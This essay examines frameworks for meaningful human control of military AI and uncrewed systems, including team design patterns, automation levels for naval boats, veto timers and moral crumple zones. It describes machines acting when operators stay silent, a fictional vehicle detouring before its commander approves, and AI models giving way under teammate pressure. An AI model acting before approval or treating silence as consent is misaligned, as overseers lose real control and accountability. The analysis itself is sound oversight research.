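Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass argue in a later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that a robot has no moral judgements to make if its instructions are precise enough. But they also place precise actions and broad goals on a continuum, so the boundary is no sharper than before. Precise instructions can also miss things. For example, a drone on a route that avoids sacred buildings may still come across a funeral procession, for which it has no orders.

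### The moral crumple zone

The rule requires that people be *able* to make the decisions that designers assign to them. When they aren't, as with the driver whose car suddenly hands back control in heavy traffic, the result is what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone a human operator who had limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology.

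In military examples the operator is usually short of time, but Elish's cases show that time alone isn't enough. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. They had many hours, but no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading they used instead was misleading. In 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had over four minutes between the airspeed sensors freezing and the crash, which killed all 228 people on board. The correct response was simple in principle, but two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and the controls gave neither pilot any feedback on what the other was doing. Much of the news coverage of both accidents focused on human error.

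Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians largely escaped blame. Only patients' reports of pain could have told them that the machine had malfunctioned, and inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public. An operator seems more likely to be blamed when she can see that something is wrong and looks as if she could have stopped it.

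Several of the patterns leave moral decisions with a person. For the first of the 2020 patterns, van der Waa and colleagues list as an advantage that the human is responsible for any moral decision "made or missed", and as a disadvantage that the human may become an "ethical scapegoat" if a team applies the pattern wrongly. For example, an operator who is watching twelve drones and misses the one over a school is responsible for a missed decision and may also become a scapegoat for it.

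Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have a better principle for such cases. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes having enough time and information. If the operator can properly watch only three drones, she should have authority over only three, and whoever gives her twelve should be responsible for the ones she misses.

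### Machines with a model of morality

Patterns 9 and 10 use an artificial moral agent, a machine with a computational model of morality, drawn with an angular heart. In pattern 9, the surveillance drone would set its own altitude to suit the situation, without a briefing. Van Diggelen and colleagues say the technology is generally considered to be in its infancy. They left both patterns out of their virtual-reality trial with soldiers so that the moral dilemmas would become apparent.

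The best argument for pattern 9 is that a machine without a moral model may do worse. As van der Waa and colleagues point out, when a supervisor misses a moral decision, the machine makes it implicitly. A drone with no moral model still flies over the garden at some height. If the enemy is jamming the radio, nobody can correct it, and no list of limits will cover everything it meets. A drone with even a crude representation of privacy might do better. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that if all the values in the model come from people, one could say that people indirectly control the decisions. They think this might be the only feasible form of prior control for highly capable machines in complex settings.

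Some critics, however, hold that a machine making moral decisions is incompatible with meaningful human control, wherever its values come from. Others object that a machine without grief, fear or regret can only simulate morality, though this may matter less to the family in the garden than how high the drone flies.

The values themselves are a bigger difficulty. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that values may prove impossible to elicit adequately, and that they change, so someone must decide when to elicit them again. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep the expected harm proportionate to the military objective, but Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a case from Afghanistan in which these well-established principles offered little guidance. Taliban fighters fired at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building that might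 have had civilians inside. The soldiers could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. If experienced soldiers find such a case difficult, it is hard to see what a designer should put in the model.

The argument from indirect control is also too broad. People choose the rules or the training data for the unmanned vessel's threat classifier, so by the same reasoning they would control each of its attacks. The rule that keeps moral decisions with people would then exclude hardly anything.

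Pattern 10 is the more modest option, and van Diggelen and colleagues think this "light form of moral agency" can be helpful in many cases. It spares the operator most of the monitoring. But they also count passing a matter to someone else as a moral decision, so the machine arguably makes one whenever it calls the operator or doesn't. A missed call is more dangerous because the operator never hears about the matter. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) repeats Asaro and Wallach's 2017 question about what capabilities a system needs to recognise that it is in an ethically significant situation. Until someone can answer that for a given machine, it would be safer to let either the machine or the operator start the handover, even though the operator would then have to do some of the monitoring again.

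## What does each of the five patterns of human control demand of people?

Leaving a moral decision to a person achieves little if she isn't in a position to make it well, so in their 2025 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues ask what people need to know to control a machine and when they need to know it. They describe five patterns of meaningful human control, numbered separately from the ten patterns of 2023. In all five, control is meaningful only if people have the mental capacity to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough in the place where it operates.

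### Control while the machine acts

In Pattern 1, one person controls a robot in real time, in a loop. The operator understands the situation, decides what the robot should do and instructs it. The robot does exactly that, and she updates her understanding from the result. Teleoperation is the clearest example, but the pattern also covers a supervisor who steps in when necessary. The robot can be a swarm if she can direct it as a single system.

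The loop depends on situation awareness. Van Diggelen and colleagues extend this term to ethics and law, using psychologist James Rest's idea that a morally aware person sees whom each action would affect and how those people would feel about it. An operator who knows the drone's height and heading but hasn't noticed that the courtyard below is somebody's home lacks situation awareness in this sense.

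The paper's example is a small reconnaissance drone, such as the Black Hornet, which one soldier can fly while on the move. The operator has to weigh civilians' privacy against the mission. The pattern fails if the radio link drops, if events move too fast for her, or if she has too much else to do. Overload seems the most likely cause of failure for a soldier who also has to watch the street.

Pattern 2 spreads the same loop over several people, who share what they know and control the machine jointly. No member needs to understand the whole situation as long as the group does, a condition called distributed situation awareness. The example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the pilot and sensor operator sit together in a ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst joining remotely.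 Training, sharp video and a secure satellite link help the crew keep control.

Adding people reduces each person's workload, but the crew can then fail if the person about to act doesn't get the relevant information from the others in time. Suppose the analyst in a four-person crew knows that a building is a school, while the sensor operator sees a gunman on its roof. Together the crew has all the facts, but the pilot can use them only if the analyst speaks up before the missile is launched.

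### Control before the machine acts

In pattern 3, a person gives the robot precise instructions hours or days in advance, and the robot carries them out alone. She receives no feedback during the mission, so there is no control loop. Human control therefore depends entirely on anticipatory awareness, her ability to foresee the morally important situations the robot may meet. This is harder than the short-range prediction in ordinary situation awareness. An operator can use what she sees now to predict where a moving truck will be in ten seconds, but to plan tomorrow's flight she has to imagine scenes that may have little to do with the present.

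The example is the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, its user specifies a radar signature, and the weapon searches for two hours and attacks a matching radar without further intervention. The time limit helps because the user has to predict only what will happen in those two hours. They add that the weapon isn't meant for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

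A rough calculation shows how much the limit helps. Suppose events the user hasn't foreseen occur at random in the search area, on average once every twenty hours. The chance that none occurs during a flight of *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/20), which is about 90% for two hours and 67% for eight. In a busier area, with one such event every two hours on average, the chance for a two-hour flight falls to 37%. Real events don't occur at such a steady rate, but the calculation shows why prior control suits a short flight over empty country much better than a long one over a town.

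In Pattern 4, the operator gives the machine a goal instead of precise instructions, and the machine chooses the actions. This suits situations where the right action depends on circumstances that become clear only during the mission, or where writing out every action would take too long. The operator still needs anticipatory awareness, and now also needs system understanding, which means knowing how the machine will turn the goal into actions. She doesn't have to be an AI expert. For example, a driver who types a destination into a navigation system only needs to know that roads lead there and that the route will obey basic traffic rules.

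Van Diggelen and colleagues use *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 fictional film in which swarms of cheap microdrones kill people whose photographs someone has uploaded, to show how pattern 4 can fail. The operator would have to know whether a drone attacks a target surrounded by bystanders, how it tells similar faces apart, and what it does when it sees only half a face. She is unlikely to know all this, so van Diggelen and colleagues judge the weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical. Goals such as "win the battle" are too ambiguous to use with this pattern at all.

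The Harpy and the microdrone differ less than they seem to, because both search for something that matches a stored template and then attack it. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that the Harpy gets detailed instructions at the level of actions, whereas the microdrone gets a loosely defined goal. But the weapons differ in how well a person can predict the match and its surroundings, since faces resemble each other and usually have other people nearby. The Harpy's user surely needs some system understanding too, though Pattern 3 doesn't require it. For instance, she should know what the weapon does if the enemy has moved the radar next to a hospital since the launch.

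### Control through teamwork

Pattern 5, human-machine teaming, is meant for complex missions, where nobody can foresee every scenario and also know how the machine would react in each. People and robots coordinate when they need to and work without contact when they can. A person joins the team on the basis of justified team trust, a well-founded belief that the robot will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. Working together then strengthens that trust. She has to stay ready to take part, whereas she could walk away after programming a Harpy. But she has less to do than under real-time control, and can work with several machines.

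Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots searching a house. The soldiers hold back while the robots scout the tight and dangerous spaces. One robot detects a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area. The other picks up an insurgent's body heat in a closet and guides the soldiers to arrest him.

Nothing goes wrong in this story, so it shows little about control. It would be more informative if the warm body in the closet might be a child, or if the soldiers wanted to leave but the robot's sensor data suggested they should stay. The pattern would fail if the robot couldn't recognise that such a moment calls for coordination, or if the soldiers trusted without good reason that it could.

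### Twenty-seven possible patterns

The five patterns come from a larger space with three dimensions, each with three options:

- What people control: the machine's actions, its goals, or the activity they share with it.
- When they control it: in real time, beforehand, or on and off as a team does.
- Who is in control: one person, several people, or people and machines together.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and van Diggelen and colleagues consider all of them viable. The ones they left out include a car's lane assistant, where driver and car both steer in real time, and a control station where one person sets waypoints for a ship. They concede that their selection may seem somewhat arbitrary, but say they chose the five that represent the most significant classes of military systems in the debate on meaningful human control.

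That is a good reason in a paper meant to inform a debate, but a designer may want some of the other 22. CODiAQ, an armed robot dog that American forces are trying out, doesn't fit neatly into the five patterns. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reports in *Від розвідки до вогню* that one operator runs it with a hand controller while the robot handles its own movement and navigation. In real time, the operator controls the weapon's actions but sets something closer to a goal for the robot's movement. One could file this under pattern 1, which allows supervisors, but then the ship with waypoints would belong there too, and van Diggelen and colleagues count that as a separate combination.

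The new set also lacks a pattern for prior control by several people, which the 2023 set had. One person has to anticipate everything. In practice, the knowledge this requires may be divided among an intelligence officer who knows the village, an engineer who knows the drone, and a commander who knows the purpose of the flight.

### When is a higher pattern justified?

Van Diggelen and colleagues say that no pattern is inherently better than the others, but they ask for a compelling reason before anyone uses a higher-numbered one. Higher-numbered patterns need more sophisticated machines. A robot that follows precise instructions needs no AI to interpret them, one that pursues goals should be able to explain itself, and a robot teammate has to keep track of what its partners know and need. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because more parties share control and indirect control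 makes it easier for the controller to evade blame.

Tempo, poor links and the number of machines are familiar limits on remote control. A fourth is that the machine may have to stay silent to avoid detection by the enemy. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), even a cable, which has the necessary bandwidth, has a limited range and is vulnerable to attack. The review concludes that legged robots need to operate without a human in the loop.

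Tempo deserves the most suspicion of these factors, because armies partly choose it. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an American officer at an exercise in Morocco says that his staff took three minutes over a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target. The officer added that systems already exist that can save more time by firing without a human in the loop. A ship's crew can't choose the speed of an incoming missile, but a staff that wants to get from three minutes to one has more choice. Its wish to be "faster than the enemy" shouldn't count as compelling until somebody has shown what it would lose by taking the extra two minutes.

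The numbering also suggests that the patterns form a single scale, which the factors don't quite support. The reason for moving from pattern 1 to pattern 2 is workload, which isn't on the list, and jamming stops a Reaper's crew as surely as it stops a lone operator. Van Diggelen and colleagues give unpredictability as a reason to prefer goals to precise instructions, which favours pattern 4 over pattern 3, but they also say that unpredictable and risky tasks may suit lower patterns better. These statements can both be true if "lower" means real-time control, but real-time control needs a link. In an unpredictable place without a link, the first four patterns all fail and the fifth doesn't exist yet, so a machine whose mistakes could kill people shouldn't be sent there.

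### One mission, four patterns

Suppose an officer needs a drone to photograph a bridge's supports before a convoy crosses at dawn. The bridge lies beyond a village, and the drone mustn't fly low over people.

| Pattern | How she controls the drone | What she no longer needs | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | She flies it herself. | | A reliable link and her full attention for the whole flight |
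| 2. Distributed | She flies, a colleague looks out for people, and an engineer studies the bridge. | The ability to watch everything at once | The same link, and colleagues who pass on the right facts in time |
| 3. Prior | The evening before, she programs a route along the river. | A link, and anyone's attention during the flight | An accurate idea of where people will be at dawn |
| 4. Goal-based | She orders the drone to photograph the supports and keep away from people. | A forecast good enough to fix every turn | A forecast of the kinds of situation it may meet, and knowledge of how it will act in them |

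Suppose three villagers are fishing under the bridge. Under pattern 1 she sees them and backs off, unless the enemy is jamming the link or she is concentrating on a crack in the concrete. Under pattern 2 her colleague should notice them. Under pattern 3 the drone flies its route over their heads, because she didn't know that people fish there. Under pattern 4 she needs to know before launch how the drone will balance the two halves of its order. It might return without photographs, in which case the convoy waits or takes a risk, or it might treat five metres as far enough from the villagers.

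The exchange also affects how long a mistake lasts. A bad judgement under pattern 1 can be over in seconds, while a drone given a bad route follows it until it lands.

She can combine patterns. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues treat meaningful human control as a property that spans longer periods and includes both prior and real-time control by several people. She could fly the drone by hand and also tell it beforehand to climb and return along the river if the link fails. This fallback needs some foresight, but much less than a whole mission under pattern 3, because the drone only has to get home.

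### Is lucky foresight control?

Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that prior control is meaningful if the person's mental picture when she gave her instructions accurately reflected what the robot then met. Suppose two officers each send a drone along the same route around a village's sacred buildings. One spent a week studying the village and asked about funerals and festivals, while the other picked the route off a map in a minute. If neither drone meets anything unexpected, both pictures were accurate as far as they went, so both officers apparently had control, although the second was merely lucky. If a funeral procession crosses the route, both lose control, including the officer who prepared well.

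A commander would learn the result of a test like this only after the flight, but needs it before. Another condition in the paper is that the person must be able to anticipate *all* moral risks in the space of possible scenarios. This at least depends on her ability rather than her luck, but nobody could meet it literally, even for a two-hour flight over a village.

A more workable standard would count foresight as control if it rests on evidence good enough for the area and length of the flight, and if the machine has a safe response when an assumption fails. The NATO working definition is consistent with this because it calls for informed choices, and a guess is not informed even if it proves correct. By this standard, the careless officer never had control, while the careful officer had it if her drone could at least recognise a crowd and turn away.

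In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee describe a related requirement called tracking, under which a machine adjusts its decisions to human moral reasoning. A drone on a fixed route doesn't do this, because it avoids the mosque's coordinates and would still avoid them if the mosque had moved. Prior control therefore works best where the relevant facts don't change. Chiou and Lee also accept that complete control is unattainable in open environments, which is a useful corrective to the demand that people account for all moral risks.

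### Is trust a form of control?

Pattern 5 makes trust the condition of control, but people can have excellent reasons to trust something they don't control, as a passenger does with a bus driver. Van Diggelen and colleagues seem to agree when they discuss the microdrones. They consider whether an operator who can't predict the drones could rely on the manufacturer and the certifying agency, and reply that those bodies are too far from the event to have made the moral decision. It isn't obvious why trusting the robot should give the operator control if trusting its maker doesn't.

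The best reply is that the soldiers' control comes from their ability to redirect the robots, not from their trust. The soldiers in the house are close by, hear from the robots and can presumably call them back. They rely on trust to decide when they can stop watching. A hundred good searches may justify a prediction about the next one, but they don't give anyone influence over it. Without the ability to redirect the robots, pattern 5 would therefore become pattern 4 with experience in place of system understanding.

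Even if trust is only permission to stop watching a machine, it has to cover the right things. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in distinguishing performance trust, which is about whether something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is about whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles every time but never take account of the civilians beside them. Justified *team* trust, with its "right things" and "right goals", needs both kinds. Ordinary experience mostly supplies performance trust, so a hundred searches with no child in a closet give little evidence of what the robot would do if there were one.

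Wood suggests that people who use opaque military AI should start out as "handlers", modelled on people who work with dogs. A handler remains clearly responsible for what the animal does. The comparison with dog handlers seems a better guide to pattern 5 than the comparison with human teammates, because a handler can know a dog well and still not leave it alone with a stranger.

Abbass, one of the three researchers behind the five patterns, has since moved towards a different idea. In *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors want commanders to state their intent and delegate the execution, as they do with subordinate officers. They conclude that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, since a machine doesn't trust anyone back. That leaves "functional confidence", a one-way trust in the machine's abilities within defined bounds, which they think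 may be enough.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a fictional robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander wants a message and a recommendation if a detour will add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour and is already partway along when the commander approves it. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative within the commander's intent.

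The decision may well have been right, as waiting could have killed the soldier. But approval after the event is not control, and we would judge the decision differently if the detour had led into an ambush. The commander could have exercised ordinary prior control by adding a sentence to the order, such as "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%." Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes low machine autonomy and micromanagement. That is a fair criticism of pattern 1 but hardly of patterns 3 and 4, where people delegate the execution too.

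Another difficulty is that Pattern 5 doesn't specify whose trust or whose control it refers to. Chiou and Lee propose judging machines by their responsivity, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. One of their preliminary criteria is that the machine puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of conflicting goals of the person beside it. In the house search, a robot that met this criterion might keep scouting when the soldier at the door wants it back, which would leave the commander in control but not the soldier.

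### Is the fifth pattern feasible yet?

Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that control through human-machine teaming was "not yet feasible", because the most sophisticated AI systems were only beginning to show elementary team behaviour. They added that large language models had brought some progress. AI has improved a great deal since, so the judgement needs checking.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers gave 18 AI models 240 tasks in small teams, where a scripted teammate caused trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure pointed to poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100. At its default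 setting, the same model scored 96.8 when the teammate behaved well and 76.6 when the teammate didn't.

A robot that is supposed to mention a hidden compartment while it maps a room under fire has to notice a need that nobody has pointed out. That is an advanced skill. The leading models were much worse at it than at refusing unsafe shortcuts and reporting misconduct, where they passed at least 93% of the tests. In a closer study, three of them took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet working day and in 72% on a busy one, which is closer to the conditions of a house search.

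The models also gave way under pressure. When a teammate threatened to walk out of a negotiation, the leading models reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of tests. This tendency could help or hinder human control, since soldiers want a robot to give way when they order it to stop but hold firm when they are about to make a mistake. Wu and colleagues tested text-based work with scripted or artificial teammates, so their scores don't show how a robot would behave with frightened people in a dark building.

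Many studies have tested real people working with AI, but the results are only partly encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* (Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that is updated as new studies appear, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. An army might accept a somewhat weaker team in return for human control, but it would need evidence that people actually had that control.

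Much of the literature can't provide this evidence, because it isn't about teams in the relevant sense. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work in full. Of the 27 that studied one person with one AI system, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration, even though such studies may involve only a person taking advice. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output, and a study that doesn't report this can hardly show that anyone's trust was justified. Shi and colleagues picked the papers for their variety, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

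Military practice with robots in buildings remains closer to the first two patterns. DVIDS's *Robotic systems transform CDTF training, enhance capabilities* (2026) describes American soldiers learning to search a site for chemical hazards with a remotely operated robot. They watched the robot's video together on a monitor, pointed out what they recognised and sketched the site. A person would have decided whether to open any closet that appeared in the video.

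"Not yet feasible" therefore still seems right for the house search, although the obstacle has changed. Software can now do a fair amount of what a teammate does, but nobody has shown that soldiers can tell, before they enter the house, which parts of the job they can safely leave to it.

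## How do patterns describe shifts of authority and information during a mission?

The officer with the bridge to photograph could choose one pattern before launch and keep it, but a ship's crew supervising several uncrewed boats can't. The crew may let the boats keep station by themselves for six hours, want to approve every move once an unidentified craft approaches, and have no time to approve anything when a missile is incoming. A pattern for such a mission has to describe how authority moves between people and machines, and what people need to know when it does.

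In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO try to describe these shifts for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They return to levels of automation, which the first team design patterns were partly meant to improve on, but apply them to the steps of a decision as well as to the whole machine.

### Eight levels and a decision cycle

The scale comes from *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, in which Proud, Hart and Mrozinski of NASA examined how autonomous a future crewed spacecraft should be. They split decisions into the four steps of the OODA loop, which the American strategist John Boyd devised to describe how people decide in combat. The steps are to observe (gather and filter data), orient (interpret the data and work out the options), decide (rank the options and choose one) and act on the choice. Each action changes what there is to observe,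 so the cycle starts again.

NASA's scale has eight levels for each step. Van Tuijn and colleagues gave each level a name and a label for the operator's place in the loop. "In the loop" means the operator must stay actively engaged in every step. "On the loop" means she only has to monitor the machine and be able to intervene, and "out of the loop" means the machine operates by itself. The last column below follows from their descriptions and NASA's table.

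| Level | Name | Operator's place | What happens if she stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Is the loop | Nothing |
| 2 | Operated | In the loop | The machine acts only as a backup in a contingency |
| 3 | Informed | In the loop | No new task starts |
| 4 | Task delegation | In the loop | After a preset time, the machine carries out its own proposal |
| 5 | Play delegation | On the loop | After a time that depends on the context, the machine carries out a prepared plan |
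| 6 | Goal delegation | On the loop | The machine has already started, and informs her |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | On the loop | The machine has already started, and informs her only if the context requires it |
| 8 | Mission delegation | Out of the loop | The machine acts, and she can't interact with it |

The numbers don't match the older ten-step list, where the veto timer is at level 6. An officer who knows one scale and reads a document based on the other could be badly misled, which is a good reason to use names instead of numbers.

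### Three patterns for a fleet of boats

The first naval pattern uses level 4 throughout. The machine proposes tasks for the boats, and the operator selects one. The second uses level 6. The operator sets goals, and the machine generates tasks, ranks them and starts the best one. She can override that task only after it has begun. Van Tuijn and colleagues regard task delegation as suitable for the near future and goal delegation as suitable for later.

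The third pattern mixes the two. Suppose a boat's radar picks up a fast contact at dusk:

- Observe: the machine gathers and filters the sensor data and puts the contact at the top of the list. The operator can call up the details.
- Orient: it labels the contact as a possible attacker and explains why. She can open an unfiltered view, with the relevant data highlighted, to check this.
- Decide: it ranks possible responses and gives its reasons. She can choose one or create her own.
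- Act: it carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way. Safety-critical or escalatory actions, which might include a warning shot, need her approval.

The first two steps are mostly level 6, the third is mostly level 4, and the fourth depends on what the boat is about to do.

Van Tuijn and colleagues list three disadvantages. The first is mode confusion, because an operator may misunderstand who is in control when the modes can vary. The second is poorly calibrated trust, because the operator may rely on the machine too much or intervene too late if it does most of the observing and orienting. The third is complexity, which may mean the system takes more work to develop.

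The second disadvantage deserves more weight than its single line in the table, because a machine that drops a contact from the list, or labels a fishing boat as a possible attacker, has already made much of the decision before the operator chooses. The unfiltered view is the safeguard, so the pattern requires an operator who can interpret raw sensor data. But she must also judge ranked options under time pressure, and the less time she has, the less likely she is to open the unfiltered view.

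Mixing levels also has a precedent in the original scale. Proud and colleagues designed it so that engineers could choose a level for each function separately, and they warned that a 5 for acting doesn't involve the same costs or training as a 5 for orienting. When they tried the method on a planned spaceplane, functions used during ascent were rated more autonomous because ascent leaves little time, and deciding was the least autonomous step. The mixed pattern therefore uses the scale as intended, while the uniform patterns apply a single level to every step.

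NASA's method also included a procedure for choosing the levels, which the naval pattern lacks. A questionnaire, with 35 questions in the version for deciding, produced one limit based on how far people would trust the function and another based on costs and benefits. The designer took the lower of the two. Proud and colleagues hadn't yet calibrated the scores, so they meant little by themselves. Still, a naval designer using this rule would have to say whether a boat waits for approval because nobody trusts it to act alone or because automating the action isn't worth the money. More testing might remove the need for approval in the first case but not in the second.

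### Two experts, then two more

Van Tuijn and colleagues built a screen for each of the two uniform patterns. Two experts in naval operations evaluated both screens in a three-step scenario that ran from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts did not clearly prefer either level in any situation, but they saw strengths in each level in different situations. The researchers then designed the mixed pattern and a new screen for it, and two other experts evaluated that screen in a similar way.

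According to the paper's abstract, expert evaluation "confirmed" that mixed-level patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities. "Confirmed" is too strong, because Van Tuijn and colleagues describe no session in which the same expert compared all three patterns. Even if both experts in the second pair had preferred the mixed pattern, two people choosing by coin toss would both pick it a quarter of the time. The experts also judged screens, and a clear screen can make a mediocre division of work look good. Experts in naval operations can judge what suits a ship's operations room, but judging "regulatory realities" also requires lawyers.

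The paper's conclusion is more careful and states that the claims about the mixed pattern still need a full evaluation. The four experts do support a smaller claim, that people who know the work see reasons to vary the amount of automation by step and urgency. That claim is plausible even without their support, and NASA had already assumed it. Nobody measured whether operators with the mixed pattern notice more, decide better or lose track of the mode.

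A larger experiment is clearly possible, because the Dutch navy, TNO and the research institute MARIN have already put 12 naval professionals through a detailed two-day simulation. The participants operated a future frigate crossing the Mediterranean with four uncrewed boats, and dealt with a suspicious vessel and then propulsion trouble on one of the boats. The experiment compared two ways of working. The measures included eye tracking, skin conductance, heart rate variability, communication patterns, observation and structured debriefings (MARIN, 2026). The same set-up could compare the three naval patterns, ideally with a few contacts that the machine has labelled wrongly.

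### Who decided when the timer ran out?

In the table of levels, the operator's silence starts to matter at level 4, but the label changes from "in the loop" to "on the loop" only at level 5. If an operator at level 4 is busy with another boat when the time runs out, she isn't actively engaged in the decision, so she isn't in the loop by the study's own definition. She is still labeled "in the loop" because the label describes what she is supposed to do, whether or not she does it.

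The interaction design pattern that accompanies the mixed pattern makes this worse. In its autonomous mode, used for routine actions, the machine acts, informs the operator and allows her to override it "where physically feasible". In "human-approved execution", used for critical actions, the machine waits for "explicit human approval or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". The team pattern says that critical actions go ahead only after human approval, with a brief reference to a level-4 veto that a commander could easily miss. The more detailed interaction pattern also treats a lack of response within the interval as approval.

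Suppose a boat's log lists twenty human-approved warning shots, one of which hit a fishing boat. The log would look the same whether the operator approved all twenty or none of them. If she didn't respond to the one that hit, the log wouldn't show whether she agreed with the machine, was still deciding, was looking at another screen, or had left the room. It also wouldn't show whether the radio link had failed, in which case a timer on board would have expired whatever she did.

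The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) explains shifts of authority much more clearly than van Tuijn and colleagues do, even though they took their way of drawing the balance of control from it. The guide illustrates its methods of control with short exchanges between a controller and a vessel. Under "directed" control, the vessel asks to turn and stays on course if the controller doesn't answer. Under "delegated" control, the vessel announces that it will turn, and it does so if the controller doesn't answer or objects after the deadline.

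The guide places an "authority divisor line" between directed and delegated control. Changing from directed to delegated control passes authority from the controller to the system. The level-4 timer works like delegated control, so the same arrangement gives the machine authority under the guide's definitions but keeps the human in the loop under the other document's.

The guide does not specify whether the organisation that operates the vessel or the manufacturer of the autonomous equipment is responsible once authority has passed to the equipment, but the controller remains responsible throughout. A controller who has lost authority but is still responsible, and whom the log records as having approved the shot, is in what Elish called the moral crumple zone.

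Timers are still not a bad idea, because the boat needs some default when nobody answers, and doing nothing can also cause harm. If another vessel is about to ram it, turning away is the better default. Turning is also the guide's own example, and the guide doesn't cover vehicles that are themselves weapons, such as torpedoes. But silence is a poor reason to fire a warning shot, since the shot can't be taken back and the operator may be silent because she is unsure.

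A timer can carry out a real human decision made earlier. An officer who sets the boats to fire after thirty seconds without an answer is exercising prior control, which requires foresight. An accurate log would record such a shot as "authorised in advance", with the officer's name and the time she set the rule. It would separately record shots that an operator approved and deadlines that passed while the link was down.

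### What does a hard lock change?

The interaction pattern lets designers "hard-lock" a critical task to human-approved execution, so that nobody can switch it to autonomous mode during the mission. Without this safeguard, a tired crew facing too many requests on the screen might switch every task to autonomous mode to stop the requests, forgetting that those tasks include firing warning shots.

But the lock fixes the task to a mode in which an expired timer counts as approval. Read literally, it stops the crew from deliberately handing over the decision, but they can still do so by not answering. To keep the decision with a person, the lock would also have to exclude the timer. NASA's table describes such a mode at level 3 for acting, where the computer "executes decision after human approval" and there is no timer. In the guide's terms, this would be directed control.

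With that stricter lock, the boat holds if it receives no reply, so an enemy who jams the link can prevent every locked action. That risk is often acceptable for a boat with nobody on board, since losing it is better than sinking a fishing boat with a family aboard. It is harder to accept when the boat is there to defend people. MARIN's model of the operations room treats the uncrewed boats as missile carriers, and a frigate under attack might not survive the wait for human approval. The better solution there would be a narrow exception that an officer authorises beforehand, like the use of Goalkeeper's autonomous mode against fast missiles in open waters. The log shouldn't record this as human approval in real time.

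The lock also depends on somebody sorting tasks into critical and routine before the mission. A task that seems routine, such as keeping the boats clear of each other, could take one of them across the bow of a foreign warship, whose captain may see this as a provocation. A lock on the task "fire warning shot" wouldn't apply. Attaching locks to circumstances as well as tasks would be safer, for example by requiring approval for any manoeuvre within a set distance of a warship. The boat would then have to recognise a warship, which brings back the problem of orienting.

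### Keeping several teams informed

An operator with a veto also needs to know what else depends on the machine's next action, which is difficult on a naval mission because more than one team is involved. Schraagen and colleagues (2021) use the term "hybrid multi-team system" for several interdependent teams of people and semi-autonomous machines. Their design patterns show team members these dependencies in real time, to support the observability, predictability and directability that coactive design requires.

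In MARIN's scenario, a boat has propulsion trouble. Suppose it was providing radar coverage for a helicopter crew. A display of the boat's status would show its operator that the engine had failed. She would also need to see that the helicopter relies on the boat's radar (observability), that another boat will leave its station in four minutes to fill the gap (predictability), and that she can stop that boat or send a different one (directability). The helicopter crew need some of the same information, although they have no authority over the boats. A pattern that covers only one operator and her boats would leave out the crew.

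*IMMENS*, a related TNO paper by Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, shows how such a display might work. It describes a system that proposes plans to a warship's command team. When a user points at an item, the system highlights everything it has linked to that item. Pointing at a medical evacuation, for instance, highlights the helicopter that will carry it out, the helicopter's position on the map and the goal of keeping personnel safe. If no helicopter is highlighted, the user learns that the system hasn't linked one to the evacuation.

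Barnhoorn and colleagues described this as a design pattern. They warned that the display shows that two things are related but not how, so a user may not be able to tell whether a constraint helps or hinders a goal.

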